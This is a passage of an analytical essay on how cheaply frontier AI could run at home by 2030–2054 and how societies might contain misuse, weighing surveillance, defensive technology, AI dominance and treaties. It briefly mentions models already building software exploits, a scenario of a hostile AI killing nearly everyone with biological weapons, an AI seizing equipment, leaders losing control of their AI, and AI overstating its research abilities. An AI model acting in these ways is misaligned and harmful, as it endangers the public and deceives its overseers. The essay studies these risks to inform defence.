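The price of electricity then limits how far the cost of computing can fall. In 2023, an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it for five years took another $3,000 of electricity. With chips 200 times as efficient, the same work would still need $15 of electricity, even if the chips were free. Cheaper chips of the present type could therefore cut the cost of computing by a factor of at most about 2,200 from its 2023 level. Ho and colleagues leave out reversible computing because it would require a very different kind of chip, one that recovers most of the energy instead of turning it into heat.

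### What a home machine might one day run

The human brain offers a rough guide to how much computing an expert's abilities require. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways to estimate the brain's computing power. One is to count the operations needed to imitate the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do the same tasks. Another is to start from a part that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole brain. A third is to calculate an upper limit from the brain's energy supply.

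Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 are needed. Neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

An H100 chip already performs about 10^15 operations a second. At the efficiency limit estimated by Ho and colleagues, a machine drawing the same 700 watts, less than many hairdryers, would perform about 2 × 10^17. That would be enough to match 200 human brains, using Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations a second per brain. If matching one brain takes 10^21, it would require 5,000 such machines drawing 3.5 megawatts, about as much as a small data centre.

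Speed alone isn't enough, however. Carlsmith stresses that the right software may be very hard to create and that memory is often the real constraint. One researcher's brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its connections, about as much memory as 300,000 of today's best gaming cards have. Moving data also takes a lot of energy. According to figures Ho and colleagues collected, fetching one bit from memory takes about 30 times as much energy as a whole 16-bit operation, and their 200-fold limit leaves out most of the energy used to move data.

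So physics does not seem to rule out a home machine with the abilities of a human expert, but we can't predict from the brain comparison when anyone will have one. Misuse is possible without such a machine, since models that fall well short of a human in some respects can already build exploits.

### Where better algorithms and copying might stop

Nobody has found a comparable physical limit for algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms bring about a 3-fold gain a year, and they cite a separate study of energy use that found a 3.1-fold gain. But these estimates cover only about two years. On a test of fixing real software, the data were too sparse to rule out zero progress.

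The price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as time passes, a sign that the easiest savings come first. If the slowdown continues, an old capability may never become as cheap as a simple extrapolation suggests.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how far developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can catch up. Training on a stronger model's answers seems to cut the compute they need several-fold, but probably not by the factor of ten required to match the leaders across a broad range of abilities. The reduction can be much larger for someone who wants only one narrow ability.

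A small copy of DeepSeek-R1 kept some of the original's abilities better than others. The original has 671 billion parameters. The copy has 7 billion, about a hundredth of the size, and scored 93% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 97% for the original. The gap was wider on a harder mathematics test, where the copy scored 56% and the original 80%, and on doctoral-level science questions, where the copy scored 49% and the original 72%. Newer small models do better, but Epoch AI's Anson Ho would be surprised if a copy a hundred times smaller could keep the full range of the original's abilities.

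Copying also requires good answers from a strong model. The leading companies could reduce the supply of those answers by keeping their strongest models to themselves or selling access only to selected customers.

### Three cases

Suppose that running a model with today's frontier ability takes $250,000 of hardware, or about six specialised chips at spring 2026 prices, and that a home user can spend $2,500. The companies don't publish the true figure. The cost then has to fall 100-fold, which takes:

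years = log(100) / log(yearly fall in cost)

Some dangerous uses might need a hundred copies of the model working at once. That would take $25 million of hardware, and the price would have to fall 10,000-fold. The table gives calculated dates for both cases, counting from December 2026, but they are not forecasts.

| Yearly fall in cost | What it represents | One copy at home | A hundred copies at home |
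|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | All the recent sources of cheaper AI continue | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 3-fold | Only algorithms improve | Early 2031 | 2035 |
| 1.4-fold | Only chips improve | 2040 | 2054 |

If chips and algorithms kept improving but nothing else did, the cost would fall by a factor of about 4.2 each year, and a single copy could run at home by early 2030.

The 13-fold rate is based on the price of renting AI, which can fall because companies cut their profit margins, and that doesn't help someone who runs a model at home. Using this rate also assumes a steady decline, but Roodman and Bye found that the decline slows from 75-fold a year to 4.7-fold within two years. If the rate fell evenly between those figures and then stayed at the lower one, a home could run a single copy in about 16 months and a hundred copies in a little over four years. These dates are close to the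 table's, so the shape of the curve matters less than whether the decline continues.

Recent experience fits the fastest case best. In 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, at least on benchmarks. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, expects one such card to run a model as good as the open-weight GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was already some months behind the frontier, so the total delay would be about two years. That estimate relies on one practitioner's forecast, but it is close to the 13-fold case.

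The last date in the table, 2054, is probably impossible because it requires a 10,000-fold improvement from chips alone, and the energy limit allows only about 2,200-fold. Without better algorithms or a new kind of chip, a hundred copies of today's best model might never run on a home computer.

### What could slow the spread

Developers could stop publishing weights, and they change their minds often enough that today's policies are a poor guide to the 2030s. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued in an essay that open models were the way forward, but Meta has since moved towards closed ones. The Chinese company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek-R1 came out. If all developers stopped publishing weights, people could still make the models they had already downloaded smaller and faster, but they would get new abilities only from models they could afford to train.

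Chips could also stay scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than capacity to produce it, and in November Epoch AI said demand for chips still exceeded supply. Gaming cards compete with data-centre chips for factory space, so a shortage can raise prices for home users too. If home hardware got no cheaper for five years, the slowest case would move from 2040 to 2045. But scarcity gives companies a strong reason to build more factories, so a shortage is more likely to last years than decades.

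Some harmful uses may need far more computing than a home machine can supply. An attacker searching a huge body of software for flaws, for example, benefits from running many copies of a model at once. Taking longer can partly make up for having fewer machines, because one machine can do in 100 days what a hundred do in one, provided that the work divides into separate pieces. This would suit someone planning a weapon over months, but it is much less useful to a hacker trying to exploit a flaw revealed by a published fix before the victim installs that fix. A group that needed results quickly could buy a hundred home machines for $250,000.

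### What could speed it up

AI that does AI research could make algorithms improve faster. If it doubled the pace, each year would bring two years of progress, a 9-fold improvement instead of a 3-fold one. People could then run a single copy of today's frontier model at home from early 2029 instead of early 2031.

In October 2026, Epoch AI considered whether AI could automate AI research and concluded, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise."

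If that changes, the leading companies will benefit first. Epoch AI points out that they can run more copies of the best models on their own research, which could widen their lead even if the gap in compute stayed the same. They could also keep the results secret. A small actor would gain mainly when a developer published a better model or the new methods leaked. Running an automated researcher on a home machine would help less, because most of the work is testing ideas, which takes a lot of compute. AI companies use more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

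Even if the leaders pull further ahead, small actors could still gain a given dangerous capability. If automated research made the leaders' models 1,000 times as efficient and one-tenth of that improvement leaked out, small actors would fall further behind, but their models would cost one-hundredth as much to run.

### A growing list of dangers

The three cases concern what AI can do today. But by the time those abilities are common, scientific advances may have created new ways to cause a catastrophe.

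Mirror life is one example. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, these would all be reversed. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in a technical report that it might be possible within one to a few decades. The group included Kate Adamala, who had once worked towards making a mirror cell.

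Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so they might largely miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria might not attack it either. The scientists feared that it could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment. Air filters would stop it as they stop other bacteria, but they can't protect crops or forests.

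Access to mirror life would not widen in step with falling AI prices. Making the first mirror cell would probably take well-funded laboratories many years, even with AI to help, so lone attackers are very unlikely to get there first. Once a mirror cell existed, the danger would grow. Living cells multiply, so someone who stole a sample would not need to repeat the work, and published methods would make it easier for the next laboratory. The scientists recommended against making a mirror cell unless new evidence shows it to be safe. If well-funded laboratories never make one, small actors would have to do the hardest part themselves.

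Automated laboratories and factories could put existing dangers within reach of more people. Most of the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial failed at the hands-on work, and a robot guided by a good AI model could do much of that work for them. Such equipment now mostly belongs to companies that can refuse a suspicious order, but someone with a robot laboratory in a private garage would not need a company's approval.

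Physical equipment has become cheaper much more slowly than AI. Roodman and Bye calculate that DNA sequencing took four times as long as AI to become 100 times cheaper, and that lithium batteries would take 18 times as long. Suppose that a small automated laboratory costs $250,000. If its price fell as fast as that of sequencing, it would cost $2,500 in about seven years. At the battery rate, that would take 32 years.

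Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* similarly predicts that the physical side of scientific research will advance less than the digital side by 2030. It adds that this will create strong incentives to remove the physical bottlenecks, so the gap may narrow in the 2030s.

### What each actor could reach, and when

The table combines the cost cases with what individuals, groups and small states can already do to show what they could plausibly reach if nobody stopped them.

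| Period | Individual | Group | Small state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now to 2030 | Advanced hacking and fraud with a rented or home model; good advice on biology, but little laboratory skill | Many copies of a strong model on servers; an attempt at a known pathogen, if it has trained biologists | The same, with its own laboratories and specialists, and perhaps a stolen frontier model |
| The 2030s | Probably today's frontier ability at home; laboratory work through hired services | Large hacking campaigns with few people; perhaps its own automated laboratory | A home-trained model as good as today's best; automated production of drones |
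| Around 2050 | Almost certainly today's frontier ability, and perhaps expert-level AI in every field | Perhaps laboratories and workshops that need almost no staff | Perhaps weapons that need a major power's industry today |

The forecast for software attacks before 2030 is the best supported. Anyone with a server can already download a model that builds complete exploits, and under the two faster combinations of trends, a home computer could run a model as capable as today's frontier models by early 2030. An individual could therefore attack more victims, more skilfully, than a small gang could a few years ago, and many of those victims will still be running old software.

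The risk of AI-assisted biological misuse before 2030 is much harder to judge without a large laboratory trial of the newest models. The main concern is people with some training and access to a laboratory, because a complete novice would still have to order materials and do delicate work by hand.

In the 2030s, small states may no longer depend on other people's models. Suppose one of today's best models cost $1 billion to train. If the cost of matching it kept falling fourfold a year, as it has recently, it would be about $4 million by the end of 2030. If only chips improved, it would be about $260 million by the end of 2030 and $35 million by the end of 2036. North Korea has stolen far more than $35 million in a single theft. It would also need data, skilled engineers and enough chips, so it might still prefer to download a model if one were available. But developers could no longer keep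 today's capabilities from it simply by refusing to publish their models.

The main uncertainty of the 2030s is whether the prices of robots and automated laboratories fall as quickly as software prices. If they do, the need for practical skill, which has stopped most people who tried to make poisons or plagues, will no longer protect anyone. If they fall more slowly, as battery prices did, most individuals in 2040 will still depend on suppliers and laboratories that can refuse them. A few years of AI price data can't show which is more likely.

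In all three cases, a home machine could run AI as capable as today's frontier models by the middle of the century, even if only chips improve and the slowest date slips by several years. Only a long halt in progress, through war, economic collapse or a deliberate ban, would clearly prevent this. It is therefore reasonable to be confident that today's AI capabilities will eventually be available to almost everyone.

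What else will be available is much less certain. In 2000, Bill Joy worried about genetic engineering, robots and tiny self-copying machines. Twenty-five years later, no one has built the tiny machines, and hackers are using language models, which he did not single out. A list written today of the dangers of 2050 will probably contain similar mistakes.

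## What could contain misuse once access can no longer be limited?

If almost everyone can eventually run AI as capable as today's frontier models, safety will depend on what people do after the dangerous abilities have spread. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an extreme version of this problem, arguing that some inventions might be so easy to misuse that civilisation could survive them only with near-perfect policing and some authority able to overrule any country.

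### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". He imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery, whereas a real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In that world, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the expelled students would have tried to guess the reason. Once the secret was out, people would have destroyed cities out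 of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen. Governments would then have had to confiscate glass and batteries and raid private homes.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone opposes, no authority can reliably make countries cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

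He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. That death toll is nearly 500 times that of the typical deliberate epidemic Righetti assumes, but many smaller attacks could add up to it. An invention can therefore be a black ball by making enormous harm fairly easy or moderate harm very easy.

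Persuading potential attackers to change their minds would achieve little against such an invention. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance how many people a new weapon would let one attacker kill, and he treats every power of ten from a million to everyone alive, a range of roughly four powers of ten, as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers makes a difference of only 0.3 of a power of ten, so it would prevent devastation in about 7% of cases. In Sotos's model, by contrast, halving the number of attackers halves the yearly risk. That result fits attacks that remain rare, whereas Bostrom has in mind weapons that thousands of people would use.

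### Is the world really so vulnerable?

Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which such a technology is extremely unlikely even if policing never improves. Nielsen complains that many technology enthusiasts take the friendly view for granted and won't discuss it.

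The fact that nobody has yet found an easy way to destroy everything is weak evidence that none exists, because someone with good theories can find possibilities that random accidents have missed. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere, which puts out ordinary fires, and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so a chemist who understood this could set the whole surface alight, though Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations.

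In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage. He also worries that planning around extreme and very unlikely cases leads to bad policy, much as unusual court cases can lead to bad laws. North Korea's growing thefts are some evidence of a trend in hacking, but a government supports those hackers. Hanson's objection still stands for killing. The case for drastic measures therefore depends mostly on imagined examples, though the hypothesis could still be true, because a black ball would cause a sudden jump in the damage small groups can do.

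Nielsen also points out that an invention's danger depends on what else exists when it arrives, which weakens the comparison with an urn. Fire is a much smaller threat to a town with fire engines and fire-resistant buildings. Bostrom partly agrees, since he wants scientists to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones. If they can, an invention's danger isn't fixed in advance like the colour of a ball in an urn.

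There are four main long-run answers, which governments could combine.

| Answer | What it must achieve | How it could fail | Cost in liberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring people and materials | Catch nearly every serious attacker before the attack | Missed attackers, false accusations, or a government that turns it on its opponents | Small for materials, extreme for people |
| Making society hard to harm | Keep a successful attack from becoming a catastrophe | Nobody pays for it, or a new weapon gets around it | Usually small |
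| Dominance by a few powers | Keep a long lead in AI and use it to stop everyone else's attacks | The lead doesn't help, or the leaders abuse it or lose control of their AI | Large, especially for people who can't vote in the leading countries |
| A treaty with enforcement | Get every important country to police its own territory | Refusal, cheating or a veto | From small to extreme, depending on what it requires |

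### Watching everyone

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. At about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world economic output. Cheaper AI lowers the cost of both this surveillance and attacks.

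Accuracy is harder to achieve. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people, would use an easy weapon of mass destruction. A system that caught 99% of them but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 other people would accuse 8 million innocent people, about 1,000 for every real attacker. Bostrom thinks that, after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up 100 innocent people for each plotter. Even that ratio would require cutting false alarms to a tenth. The system would also miss 80 attackers, which civilisation could survive if each ruined a city, but not if each could release a disease that kills billions.

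The remedy could also lead to tyranny. Amodei points out that dictators now depend on people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. AI could do that work, read everyone's messages and list all those who disagree with the government, including people who have never said so openly. A regime with such a system could crush an opposition movement before it had fully formed. This danger exists whether or not the world is vulnerable, but a real threat of mass murder would give governments a strong reason to build the system.

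Bostrom admits these dangers and doesn't judge whether the surveillance would be worth it overall. As safeguards, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can operate the system, and showing officials only the information they need. Nielsen writes that "the bad news is you now live under Big Brother", but he still wants researchers to look for a form of surveillance that strongly guarantees people's freedom. He is surprised by how little harm Apple seems to have done, although it knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens. That isn't very reassuring, because Apple can't arrest its customers. Nielsen acknowledges this difference, and he doesn't have a finished design for such a system.

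Watching materials restricts liberty much less. Bostrom suggests checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories and having a few supervised companies make DNA to order, so that customers don't need their own machines. Most people would never notice these measures. But the measures work only while an attack needs something scarce, as nuclear weapons still do. They can't stop hackers, and they would be much less effective against biological attacks if people had laboratories at home.

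### Protecting the targets

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the freedom tag because "the center is often itself the source of risk". *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) proposes decentralised and democratic defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving a central authority more power. He imagines an outbreak in 2042, when most buildings already filter their air and pocket testers are updated within a day to detect the new virus. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak in two months without forcing the other 40% to do anything.

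Buterin (2025) gives some rough numbers in *My response to AI 2027*, a reply to a scenario in which a hostile AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He supposes that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together, these would cut the spread 18-fold. Someone with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so even measles would struggle to spread.

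The calculation depends heavily on how many people are covered. If each measure worked in only half of the situations where people infect one another, the combined reduction would be less than threefold, enough to stop seasonal flu but not measles. The figures for each measure are also guesses, and some of the technologies are still in development.

The main obstacle is who pays. A shop that installs air filters also protects other businesses' customers, so it has little reason to buy as many as society needs. Nielsen considers this kind of gap between private profit and public safety a central problem, and suggests taxing AI companies for the harm their products do. Buterin would make the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI took it over and used it to cause a catastrophe. Liability might work well for a cloud company, but a small clinic could go bankrupt, so it would also need help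 securing its machines.

Buterin sums up his approach as arming the sheep with better armour instead of hunting down all the wolves. He concedes that his biological defences don't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized drones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also prefers armour where possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because nobody could live in body armour. He therefore wants to choose between the two approaches case by case (Kokotajlo, 2025, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*). This seems right, because air filters and verified software are practical defences, but people still need police to protect them from bombs.

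### Could the strongest AI police everyone else?

Bostrom says that one superpower could in theory stabilise a vulnerable world if it were strong enough to impose rules on everyone else in an emergency. Amodei hopes that the United States and its democratic allies will lead in powerful AI so they can contain autocracies and limit their abuses. His company would supply this coalition, but he also counts AI companies among the dangers.

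A lead in AI helps only where better AI can stop the harm, as it often can in software. Toner expects defending against weaker models with stronger ones to work "to some extent in some cases". A lead would do little to stop a disease after its release, so the leading powers would have to find the attacker beforehand, which means monitoring laboratories, materials or people in every country. Against biological attacks, dominance is therefore useful mostly for imposing surveillance on countries that don't want it. Amodei considers mass surveillance of a democracy's own citizens completely illegitimate, so the coalition he wants would still be vulnerable to lone attackers in its own countries.

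The lead would also have to last. Amodei thinks it might grow, because each generation of AI can help build the next. Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lead could be decisive if AI improves fast enough. Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of rapid AI progress, replied that six months matters little when installing physical equipment takes years. They were discussing a contest between rival AI systems, but the reply applies to small attackers too, because a government can't put filters in every school in six months.

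Finally, the leaders would have to behave well and keep control of their AI for as long as they dominated. Buterin thinks a single dominant power could make everyone less safe, because nobody else could resist if its AI turned against people. He expects armed forces to demand exemptions from any safety rules. Amodei worries that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Having several leading powers would reduce the danger of one ruling the world, but he warns that each could still oppress its own people.

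Dominance therefore replaces one risk with another. Righetti's scenario of AI-assisted epidemics has a yearly risk of about 1%, which comes to 39% over 50 years. Suppose that dominance removed this risk entirely but carried a yearly risk of 0.5%, an invented figure, of permanent tyranny or of losing control of the AI. That would come to 22% over 50 years. Accepting it would be a terrible choice if the typical epidemic killed 2.5 million people and the tyranny could never be undone. It might be worth accepting if the alternative were the near-certain devastation that Bostrom describes. Nobody knows the true risk from dominance, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

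### A treaty that someone enforces

A treaty could spread the power more widely, but nearly every country would have to join. Bostrom argues that if one person anywhere could start a pandemic that killed billions, other governments could not accept even one state that failed to control its citizens. They would treat it like a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy.

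The Cold War gives little reason to expect such cooperation quickly. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and Bostrom estimates that getting rid of most of the weapons could have saved more than $10 trillion, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. Kokotajlo would like countries to govern advanced AI together, roughly as the UN Security Council works. A political science student replied that China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto the Council's decisions. Rules enforced through the Council would therefore bind small countries much more tightly than these five.

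This matters less for misuse by small actors than for rivalry among great powers, since none of the five would gain from helping a terrorist make a plague. Amodei generally doubts that countries will cooperate on AI, but he sees some chance of it here because "Even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks." A narrow agreement on laboratories and DNA machines would also be much less intrusive than one that required every government to watch its citizens.

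Buterin suggests a way to shut down industrial AI chips in an emergency. The chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military, all approved their use every week. Each approval would have to cover every chip, so no country could exempt its own. He hopes this could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in a crisis. He leaves out home computers to avoid putting a switch in everyone's laptop. The shutdown could delay a dangerous new capability, but it wouldn't affect anyone misusing a model that already runs on a home computer.

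### The loner, the group and the nuclear state

| Answer | Lone individual | Group | Small nuclear-armed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Has to notice one person, who may confide in nobody | Easier, because members talk to one another and some inform | Outsiders see little, because the government controls the territory |
| Protecting targets | Works whatever the motive | Works, though a group can try several methods | Works against hacking and disease, not against a nuclear strike |
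| Dominance | Little use without surveillance | Can threaten its hosts or raid its bases | Can threaten the leaders, but not safely disarm them |
| Treaty | Works only through each country's police | Leaves fewer places to hide | Can refuse to join, or cheat |

Deterrence is missing from the table because any of the four answers can include it. In simplified form, an attacker holds back if:

chance of being identified × cost of the punishment > expected gain from the attack

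Someone who plans to die has little reason to fear punishment, so even the certainty of being identified won't deter them, as Bostrom notes of the "apocalyptic residual". The same may be true of a doomsday cult, but not of a ransomware gang. Deterrence is most promising against the rulers of a small state.

Deterrence still depends on finding out who was responsible. Generous and colleagues warn that AI could help attackers create weapons that are hard to trace, such as diseases that take a long time to cause symptoms, or help them spread false evidence that points to someone else. If the chance of being identified fell from 90% to 10%, the punishment would have to be nine times as severe to deter equally well. That isn't possible when the original threat was already to destroy the government.

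Disarming such a state by force would be extremely dangerous. If it had 50 nuclear warheads and a surprise attack had a 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all of them would be 8%. Even with a 99% chance for each, there would be a 39% chance that at least one survived, and a single warhead could kill hundreds of thousands of people in a large city.

Much stronger AI might change this. Amodei suggests that it could find hidden nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He raises this as a danger to democracies, but a dominant power might use the same methods against a country like North Korea. Fear of losing their weapons would then give North Korea's rulers a reason to fire first in a crisis, even if they held no apocalyptic beliefs. Bostrom calls the general problem "safe first strike".

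A small nuclear state is therefore easier to contain than to disarm. Other countries can threaten to retaliate for mass killing, and make clear that they won't try to overthrow the government if it refrains. Deterrence would not stop theft, which North Korea already gets away with, and it could fail if the government were about to fall anyway. The state's scientists, pathogens and weapons might then pass to groups that nobody can deter.

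### What has to come first

Protections for buildings and critical software take years to install, so work on them has to start early. They also reduce ordinary infections and thefts, which makes them worthwhile even if Bostrom is wrong about "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them. Rules for DNA synthesis machines and automated laboratories are just as urgent, because a government can require safeguards in new machines far more easily than it can find old ones that are already in private hands.

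Laboratories that can trace a pathogen or a cyberattack to its source also need to exist before an attack, or the threat to retaliate won't be believable. Negotiators should start early on a narrow treaty because, as Bostrom notes, one reluctant country can delay an agreement for decades.

Legal limits on surveillance are less obvious but equally pressing, because they will be much harder to pass once officials depend on it. Bostrom thinks societies might drift into something close to his Panopticon without any emergency, because cameras and AI keep getting cheaper and more convenient. Amodei notes that American law might already allow the government to record all public conversations, which AI could then search for signs of disloyalty. He supports new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

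Universal surveillance and a single dominant power can wait. Bostrom raises a serious objection to waiting. He uses "black ball" to mean a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and one might give only days or hours of warning, while a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. He considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, but accepts that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would make oppression more likely even if nobody intended it. The danger of abuse would begin as soon as the system existed, but the technology that would justify it may never appear.

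The case for waiting to build a surveillance system would weaken if scientists found good evidence that one person could soon kill millions with ordinary materials, and that no filter, vaccine or control on equipment would stop it. Governments that had waited would then have to build the system in a hurry, and it might not be ready before the first attack.
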